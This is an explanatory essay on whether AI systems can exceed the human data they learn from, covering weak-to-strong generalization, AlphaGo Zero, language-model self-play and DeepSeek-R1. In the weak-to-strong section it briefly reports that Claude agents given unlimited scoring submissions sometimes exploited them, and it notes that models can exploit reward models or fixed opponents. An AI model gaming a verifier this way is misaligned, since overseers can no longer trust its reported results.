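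The argument shows that training would reward the discovery, but not that a network would make it. Planetary positions make up so little of any library that a network could predict them badly with almost no effect on its average error. It might also find another way to predict them.

### Opinions, observations and tacit knowledge

Cunningham illustrates the difference between beliefs and records with two prompts. One asks where Venus will be on 16 June, and the other is an unfinished record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". A model with better priors than the astronomers should answer the question with their theory, because their writing usually answers such questions that way, but it should complete the record with the true position. If someone asked it about undiscovered patterns, it would reply like a scientist of the period that none were known. A user would have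 to collect its predictions and analyse them to find any new patterns the model had learned.

A language model could therefore have knowledge that ordinary questions do not bring out. When he wrote, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people through better priors. His nearest evidence was research since the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas made better clinical judgements than experts when both had only a few facts. He also proposed a test for image recognition. Researchers would take new photographs of dogs, or blur old ones, so that they knew the right answers without asking anyone to label the pictures. A program trained only on human labels might recognise dogs that people miss.

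His tacit-knowledge mechanism relies on a different gap, between what people can judge and what they can explain. Suppose a poster's appeal depends on whether it has bright colours (q₁), a long caption (q₂) and a face (q₃), each counted as +1 if present and −1 if absent. When a designer sees a poster, she immediately and accurately rates its appeal as 3q₁ − q₂ + 2q₃. But she believes long captions help, so she designs posters by the rule 3q₁ + q₂ + 2q₃ and includes all three features. Her poster scores 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. If she saw the same poster without the long caption, she would rate it 6.

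A machine that has learned to predict her reactions can score all eight possible posters and choose that one. Its judgement is no better than hers, but it can search the possible posters in a way that she cannot. With 30 features there are about a billion combinations, so a program would need a faster method than trying each one, such as reinforcement learning. Cunningham sees image generators as an example, since programs recognise pictures about as well as an average person but are far better at making them. As with the summaries trained on human ratings, the search goes beyond imitation. It depends on the learned scores being accurate, because a poster's high score can come from a mistake about her taste as easily as from a real preference.

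### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment much like the one with Brahe's journal. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position, even for solar systems outside its training data.

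They then tested what the network had learned by retraining it on a small amount of new data and observing how it filled in the rest. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data allow several, and it plays the same role as Cunningham's priors. According to Newton, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to predict this force. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

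The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. A learner that directly received the masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

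An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why good prediction was not enough. Vafa and colleagues retrained a model that predicted legal moves well to reproduce the whole board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model had learned about as much of the board as its original task required. The case of the orbits is similar. The simulated planets did not attract each other, so each followed an exact ellipse, which Kepler's geometry is enough to predict. Knowing about force would not have improved the predictions.

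Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that models trained on orbits fail to apply Newtonian mechanics. This does not undermine their claim about prediction, since the network would have been excellent at forecasting Brahe's entries. Their claim that such an AI would have every reason to develop scientific insights is weaker, because training rewards an insight only where it improves predictions.

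*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The network had to learn from examples which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this too roughly to calculate distances. In a simpler test, a network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn the symbols' order equally well when the number of symbols doubled.

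Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. Given a long record of past positions, this network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. Given only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force. A few positions are not enough to fit an ellipse reliably, but in Newtonian mechanics the last two determine the next.

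The same kind of data led to Kepler's account or Newton's depending on what the learner assumed. None of these assumptions contains the law of gravity, and all of them are general enough to use elsewhere. But Liu and colleagues chose them knowing which law they were looking for. Their result shows how much a good prior can add to a set of records, but not how a machine would find such a prior for a law that nobody knows yet.

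### Language models from before 1931

A more literal version of the thought experiment is to train a language model only on old text and see whether it can anticipate what came later. Researchers train these models from scratch because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), asking a modern model to forget recent history does not work reliably. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. It also suggests similar tests with the helicopter, photocopying and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

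Their first results are much more modest. They measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were according to talkie. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also tested talkie in Python, a programming language created decades after its training data end, giving it a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. All its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of reversing an operation. Larger models of this kind did slightly better, but models of the same design trained on the web did far better.

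Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and other historical models on events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoff dates, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly level. This is good evidence that the cutoffs work, but not that the models can foresee later events.

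If these models failed to discover relativity now, we would learn little about imitation, because they are weak in general. On a set of easy science questions, Luo and colleagues' model scored 43% and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. Old books are also hard to scan. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people.

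Success would also be hard to trust, because even one stray footnote about relativity in the training data could let a model recall a discovery instead of making it. Despite filtering, talkie picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". The standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some later text, so its developer made a separate version for experiments on discovery, described in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

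### Predicting later scientific results

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, tested modern models on scientific results that postdate the models' training data. In one task, a model proposed chemical formulas for materials with specified properties. In the other, it proposed changes to DNA that would make genes more or less active in a specified way. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a later result.

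The researchers varied how many of the facts in the training set appeared only once. Models trained on more of these facts made more discoveries. This held in both fields and in two model families. The diversity of the training set did not explain the difference. The effect weakened when repeated training left the models' probabilities less accurate.

Their explanation builds on a 2024 theory by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about why language models state falsehoods. If many facts in a sample appear only once, the sample probably omits many others. A model whose probabilities reflect this will often produce statements it has not seen. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model would have almost no chance of discovering a new fact, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

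Uzunoglu and colleagues assume instead that what is already known makes some unseen statements more plausible than others. Suppose 20% of a model's output is new, half of that is plausible, and each plausible statement has a 20% to 50% chance of being true. Then 2% to 5% of its output would be discoveries, and each discovery would come with one to four plausible falsehoods. Prior knowledge reduces the number of statements to check, but identifying the true ones requires a verifier, such as an experiment.

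These models come closer than talkie to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because they produced correct results that were not in their training data. But the results were of the same type as the training examples, and a new formula for a material is a much smaller step than a new theory of why materials behave as they do.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

Researchers can test the value of prior knowledge more directly by giving a capable model a less capable teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, to study how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to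 see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap (15 of 30 percentage points). A student that only matched its teacher would recover none of it.

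Students did better than their teachers in almost every setting, although by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging students to trust their own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the weakest teachers, over 40% with some stronger ones | Using models of intermediate size as teachers in between |
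| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training on the text of the task first, without labels |

When the smallest teacher trained the largest student, encouraging confidence raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Burns and colleagues say that with unlimited data a student would copy its teacher's mistakes and do no better than the teacher. The students avoided this partly because they trained only briefly on limited data. They had also learned a lot about language in pretraining, so the correct rule for a task was often easier for them to learn than the smaller teacher's irregular mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them.

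Students still copied some of their teachers' mistakes. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time and a student gives the same answer as the teacher 70% of the time. The student must then be repeating a mistake on at least 10% of the questions. Burns and colleagues consistently found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, often by a wide margin. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student learned the teacher's mistakes. If the researchers had been able to stop training at the best moment, students would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language questions.

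### Later explanations and a large improvement

Later mathematical work has examined why students improve on their teachers, mostly in models much simpler than a language model. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) identifies one source of improvement as variance, the part of a teacher's error that depends on which examples it learned from. When variance dominates, a student can always improve on the teacher. The effect resembles the way voting removed weak chess players' scattered mistakes. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found that the student's error can shrink with the square of the teacher's, so that when the teacher's error falls by a factor of 10, the student's falls by a factor of 100. They also identified conditions in which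 the student does not improve at all.

A student doesn't need more capacity than its teacher to outperform it. In the linear setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the two are identical, but the student sees too few labelled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. If most of what it fails to reproduce is error, it becomes more accurate than the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends avoiding too much training, which can remove this advantage. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

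The largest improvement has come from methods that rely more on the student. Wen, Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the problem for five days, running their own experiments and sharing their findings, and recovered 97%.

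One of Claude's methods, which recovered 93%, found a pattern inside the student that separated better answers from worse ones, without using any labels. It then gave more weight to examples where this pattern matched the teacher's labels, and rewarded the student for choosing the same answer when the two options were swapped. The teacher's labels were still useful, but much of the information came from the student.

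These methods worked less well when the student started with weaker judgements or preferences. One transferred to mathematics but not to programming, where the student's own judgements were much poorer. Another brought no measurable improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, because the researchers could not elicit a clear enough preference from it before training. The students never trained on correct labels, but the copies of Claude could submit answers for scoring without limit, and sometimes exploited this. The 97% therefore also reflects a search guided by a verifier, even though the student was learning from an unreliable teacher.

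### Weak students with a strong teacher

The result is very different when the teacher is stronger than the learner. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande and colleagues, examined a popular way of building cheap chatbots. Developers collected answers from a stronger system such as ChatGPT and trained a smaller model to reproduce them, as with Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala. The smaller models picked up the stronger chatbot's style more than its ability. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes the finding as a continuing lag in factual accuracy and problem solving.

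An example answer about medieval law can teach a model the tone, length and layout of a good answer, which carry over to other questions. The facts in it help only with questions about those same facts. A model can therefore learn from the example to explain medieval law clearly if it already knows the law, but otherwise it can learn only to sound knowledgeable.

More extensive copying can transfer more than style. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied models that learned from a teacher's outputs while pretraining on 50 billion tokens. Stronger teachers improved students of every size on every measure. Weaker teachers also helped on other tasks and unfamiliar kinds of text, but they all made the largest student worse at predicting text like its training data. A student acquires its knowledge during pretraining, and training on a small set of chatbot answers leaves most of that knowledge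 unchanged.

Burns and colleagues' strong students seem to have used the labels mainly to learn what the task was. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as after full training, and five examples cannot teach much about ethics or grammar. The students had already gained the ability by pretraining on text by people who were far better at these tasks than the small teacher model. They therefore exceeded the teacher that labelled their examples, but not the people who wrote that text. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic, because the training text would contain no such examples of abilities beyond the human level, and those abilities might be harder to bring out.

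## From AlphaGo to language-model self-play

Researchers have trained similar systems to play the board game Go with and without human demonstrations, so we can measure what imitation contributes. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every possibility. DeepMind's AlphaGo started by imitating human players, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human demonstrations and became much stronger.

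### What AlphaGo learned from people

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. The researchers first trained a network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 online games by strong amateurs. At its best, the network predicted the move a person had played 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. Small differences in accuracy made a large difference to playing strength. A network that predicted 55.9% of moves correctly won 67% of its games against one that predicted 55.4%.

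Without search, the move-predictor played well below the level of the people it copied, as did the chess models trained on grandmasters' games. It was rated 1517, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. A program rated 1298 had reached 2 dan on the same website, where the top amateur rank is 9 dan and each dan is worth roughly 230 points. The network therefore played at about 3 dan, while the people it copied were ranked 6 to 9 dan.

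The researchers then trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself in one day, receiving a reward for each win and a penalty for each loss. After this training, it beat the original network in more than 80% of games, a gain of about 240 points.

Search added far more, raising the rating of AlphaGo's original move-predictor by about 900 points to 2416, although everything the program had learned still came from human games. That rating is roughly 7 dan, within the range of its demonstrators. Adding a network trained on self-play to judge positions brought the rating to 2890, just below Fan Hui's 2908, and running the program on many machines brought it to 3140.

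### How search improves on a guess

AlphaGo knows the rules, so it can try out moves in simulation before choosing one. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + cP√T/(1 + N). Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used this move, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is how often the search has tried it. T is the number of simulations that have tried any move from this position, and c is a constant.
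2. When the program reaches a position it has not examined, the network gives a probability to each possible next move.
3. The program estimates who is winning. AlphaGo averaged the judgement of the network trained on self-play with the result of quickly playing the game to its end, using a cruder move-predictor.
4. It adds this estimate to the averages of all the moves that led there.

After many simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

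Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but A leads to positions with a 45% chance of winning and B to positions with a 55% chance. The search tries A first. As it tries A more often, the second part of the formula shrinks for A, and B's better results count for more. After 1,600 simulations with c set to 1, the program has tried A about 210 times and B about 1,390 times, so it plays B. The network's first guess was wrong, but it gave B a high enough probability for the search to try it.

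AlphaGo was stronger when its search used the original imitation network than when it used the version improved by reinforcement learning, even though the improved network was the better player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Human games were therefore a useful source of plausible moves, even when the imitator chose poorly among them.

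### Learning from the search

AlphaGo used the results of its search only to play the current game, while AlphaGo Zero also learned from them. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a network that played at random and had it play against itself, using a search of 1,600 simulations for every move. They then trained the network to give each move the same probability that the search had given it.

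In the example, training would push the network's probabilities from 60:40 towards 13:87. The next time a similar position came up, the network would favour B immediately, and the search could use its simulations to look further ahead. The better moves the search found would become the next training data. The network also learned to predict the winner of each game, which tied its evaluations of positions to game results.

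AlphaGo Zero learns to choose moves using the same measure of error that language models use in pretraining, except that the target comes from a search instead of a person. The network copies the search's choices whether the game ended in a win or a loss. It therefore learns partly by imitation, but its demonstrator is the same network with search added, which plays better than the network alone.

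The network never matched this demonstrator. At the end of the longest training run, its rating was 3055 on its own and 5185 with search. As in Henrich's model, the copies can be much worse than the original as long as each generation's best player is better than the previous generation's best. AlphaGo Zero also kept its best version. A new network replaced the current one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it, so luck alone would rarely promote a network that was no better.

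### The same network with and without human games

To compare self-play with imitation directly, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human amateur games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. The imitator also played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours of training and became much stronger.

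The researchers also write that the imitator was better at predicting who would win professional games, but their table gives the self-taught network the smaller error, 0.177 against 0.207. Since the imitator learned only from amateurs, the test doesn't show how well it would have played after training on as many professional games.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 specialized chips while the older version used 48. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games.

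| Player | Learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move-predictor without search | People | 1517 |
| The same move-predictor with search | People | 2416 |
| AlphaGo on many machines (beat Fan Hui in 2015) | People and self-play | 3140 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | People and self-play | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 in January 2017) | People and self-play | 4858 |
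| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play | 3055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | 5185 |

Some of this progress came from better network design rather than self-play. In a separate test, two design improvements each added about 600 points. The most informative comparison in the table is between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11. Master also used some hand-designed features, so the human data may not explain its loss, but the result shows that starting without human games did not put AlphaGo Zero at a lasting disadvantage.

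AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later played previously unknown variants more often. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

Silver and colleagues write that human data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". Their experiment supports this for a network that copies human moves, even when it is combined with search during play. It also shows that copying can be part of a process without that ceiling, if the demonstrator keeps improving.

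### What Go provides and most language tasks do not

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but it had the exact rules. It could therefore work out the result of any sequence of moves without human help and play millions of games using only computing power. Every finished game also had a definite winner, because the rules determine the score and the compensation for playing second includes a half point, which prevents draws.

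Self-play also gave the system an opponent of its own strength at every stage. A beginner who plays only champions loses whether her moves are good or bad, so she learns little from the results. Against an equal, a slightly better move can decide the game. DeepMind later used the same general method in AlphaZero for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Like Go, both games have exact rules and clear results.

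Most writing has nothing like the rules of Go, because no set of rules determines how readers will react to an essay or which of two essays is better. Some tasks are closer to Go. A computer can run a program and check its output, a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof, and a language model can play a board game by writing down its moves. These tasks have a verifier, but they still need a source of problems of the right difficulty.

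Go is also easier to learn from scratch. Even two random players eventually finish a game, and one of them wins, so there is a result to learn from at the start. A network that wrote random characters would almost never produce a working program, so self-play systems for language models start from a model pretrained on human text. This includes systems with "zero" in their names, where "zero" means that the later training uses no human-written problems or answers.

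### A model that writes its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model both to invent programming problems and to solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add one, with 3 as the input and 7 as the output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from several examples and a short description. Python runs every proposed program before training to confirm that it works and gives the same result twice. It then checks the model's answers.

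When the model proposes a problem, its reward depends on how often it can solve the problem itself. If its success rate is s, the reward is 1 − s, except that a problem it never solves earns nothing. A problem solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, and one solved in seven out of eight earns 0.125. This reward takes the place of the well-matched opponent in Go, although it favours problems the model rarely solves over those it solves half the time.

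The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialized for programming and gave it one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Self-play raised the model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on programs. Its average across mathematics and programming rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

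Two other comparisons make the result look less dramatic. On mathematics alone, the best model trained on human-written problems scored 45.8%. When Zhao and colleagues started from the general version of Qwen2.5, self-play raised the overall score from 39.8% to 46.8%, almost the same as the 46.7% scored by the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. Self-play replaced a lot of human-prepared training material here, but it did not take the model far beyond what such material could achieve.

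Larger starting models gained more. The gains were 5.7 points for a programming model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On the kinds of problem used in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the larger two were still improving after 200 training steps. When the researchers trained the model only to solve the problems it proposed, and not to propose better ones, the overall score fell by just 1.4 points.

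### Practising on simple games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, stayed closer to AlphaGo Zero. They trained language models to play tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves, with the result of each game as the only reward. To see whether practice at games would improve reasoning elsewhere, they tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger, 32-billion-parameter model.

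| Starting model | Before | After imitating the larger model | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play had the highest average in every row, but it added 8 to 10 points to the three base models and no more than 2 to the others, which had already had further training. Since it would be hard to learn much new mathematics from tic-tac-toe, this suggests that much of the base models' gain came from becoming better able to use what they already knew, which other kinds of training can also achieve.

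The choice of opponent mattered. Models that played against random opponents got worse. A model that played against a fixed version of Google's Gemini went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but its reasoning scores stopped improving once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model's scores on the other tests continued to rise for longer. Liu and colleagues see a sign of a constantly rising challenge in its win rate, which stayed between 50% and 52% against a slightly earlier version of itself. This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because a model that had stopped learning would also win half its games.

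The researchers also had to prevent a failure they call "thinking collapse", in which the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none. This happened when they didn't correct for the advantage that one side has in many games, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. Without a correction, a model can receive credit for a win it owes to its position. They corrected for this by comparing each result with the average for that side.

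### Why self-play can stall or collapse

In board games the rules exclude every illegal move, but a language model can write problems that are ambiguous, trivial or impossible. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated two safeguards against this, a filter that decides which of the model's problems enter training and the reward for solving them. With a strict filter, training remained stable under every reward they tried, even one that rewarded the model only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, no reward they tried kept it stable.

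Giving the part of the system that wrote problems access to correct answers made training collapse faster when the part that solved them earned rewards only for consistency. The cleaner problems made it easier for the solver to settle on answers that were consistent but wrong. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that collapse is the default when either safeguard fails. That overstates the finding, because a strict filter was enough on its own to prevent collapse in these experiments.

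Some systems have no outside check on answers. *SPADE* (2026) describes one in which a model receives only a topic, writes its own problems and treats its most common answer to each as correct. This is the same kind of vote that improved the weak chess models, and it has the same weakness, because training reinforces any mistake the model usually makes.

R-Zero, another system that starts without human-written problems, trains one copy of a model to set problems at the edge of what another copy can solve. Its improvement levelled off, but according to *SPADE*, a later system, PasoDoble, kept improving beyond that point. PasoDoble bases its problems on pretraining text, so its further progress came with more human-written material.

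*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and Zhou, 2026) applies self-play to practical planning problems, such as finding the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements. A model writes a problem in words, together with its mathematical form and a program that solves it, and then tries to solve the problem from the words alone. Without any human-prepared problems, it matched the best methods that use them, and it did considerably better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Software can reliably check the calculation, but it is harder to check that the formulas match the words, and translating words into formulas is much of the skill the model is supposed to learn.

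In Go, self-play produced a program better than the best human players. In these experiments, it has only helped small models match or surpass similar models trained on human-prepared material. The 7-billion-parameter programming model in *Absolute Zero*, for instance, solved only 20% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for American high school students. The difference is partly due to scale, because AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, while the models in *SPIRAL* trained on about 51,000 samples of play. AlphaGo Zero also practised the task it was tested on, whereas these models were trained on one kind of task to see whether they would improve at another.

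### From machines back to people

People can also copy machines. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a person would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. A model that always played the most likely human move would never have chosen it. *Machine culture*, by Brinkmann and colleagues, describes research on how professional Go changed afterwards. The quality of professionals' decisions, as rated by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the match. Players also began to play moves unlike either AlphaGo's or those of earlier professionals, so they had not simply memorized AlphaGo's moves.

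This historical evidence cannot show exactly what caused the improvement. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested the process with 1,155 people. Participants made ten moves through a network of points, and each move won or lost them money. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people tend to avoid, to reach much larger rewards later. A program trained by reinforcement learning found this strategy after practising on 1,000 networks in five minutes, during which a person could practise on six.

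The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines, and all later players were human. From the second generation on, each player saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying alone. The players knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

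In the populations without machines, only one of the 600 participants discovered the best strategy. In the 15 populations with machines, the first generation of learners chose a machine as their demonstrator 90% of the time, and the strategy survived to the end in nine populations. The average advantage over the all-human populations fell from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last, although both estimates are uncertain. Between 30% and 50% of the players in each of these generations could explain in writing that accepting early losses was worthwhile, so many of them had learned the principle and not just a sequence of moves.

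Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy can change what people do in the long run if it is hard for people to discover, possible for them to learn and teach, and visibly better than what they already do. Their computer simulation supports this. Machines had a larger effect in it when learners copied the most successful player than when they copied a player chosen at random. Go strategies meet all three conditions. The researchers contrast them with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than people can. Scientists use AlphaFold's predictions but have not learned from it how to make them themselves.

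## Reinforcement learning after pretraining: new abilities or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning for most language models uses problems that people wrote and can already answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a base model can gain from this. It applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Zero straight after pretraining, without training it on worked human solutions in between, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

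### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers suspected that copying human reasoning would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. They also point out that written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a solver needs. For each question, training had four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers at a temperature of 1, each with some reasoning followed by a final answer.
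2. A program checks the final answers. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, and it runs computer code on test cases. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (The model also earns a reward for marking where its reasoning ends, which the examples below ignore.)
3. The program compares each answer with the rest of its group. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).
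4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
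| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect. If all 16 answers to a question are right or all 16 are wrong, every answer's score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from that question.

Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, and the model wrote about 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million in total. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably, and it did not use another neural network to score reasoning because the model might learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

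### What the training changed

The 77.9% score is for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students. It rose to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of the model's several answers to each question. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's, so the model met Cunningham's weak standard. In programming contests, it did better than about 80% of human participants, which is far from the strong standard.

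The largest gains were on hard problems. On a standard set of competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. On the easier levels, the model quickly reached 90% to 95% and then stopped improving.

Its answers also grew much longer. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers present this as the model developing new ways to reflect on its work. But they doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the higher limit may explain some of the late change.

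Before this training began, the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had also been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, which included a great deal of human reasoning, mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* says this pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so not all of its demonstrators were human.

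R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the public version, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first trained the base model to imitate a few thousand examples of more readable reasoning. This made the reasoning easier to follow, but the model scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which they blame on the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then produced most of the mathematical gain, raising the score to 74.0%. After further stages of both kinds of training, the final model reached 79.8%.

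### Giving the base model more attempts

Testing a model once per problem cannot distinguish problems it never solves from those it solves one time in a hundred. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model even when each has hundreds of attempts per problem.

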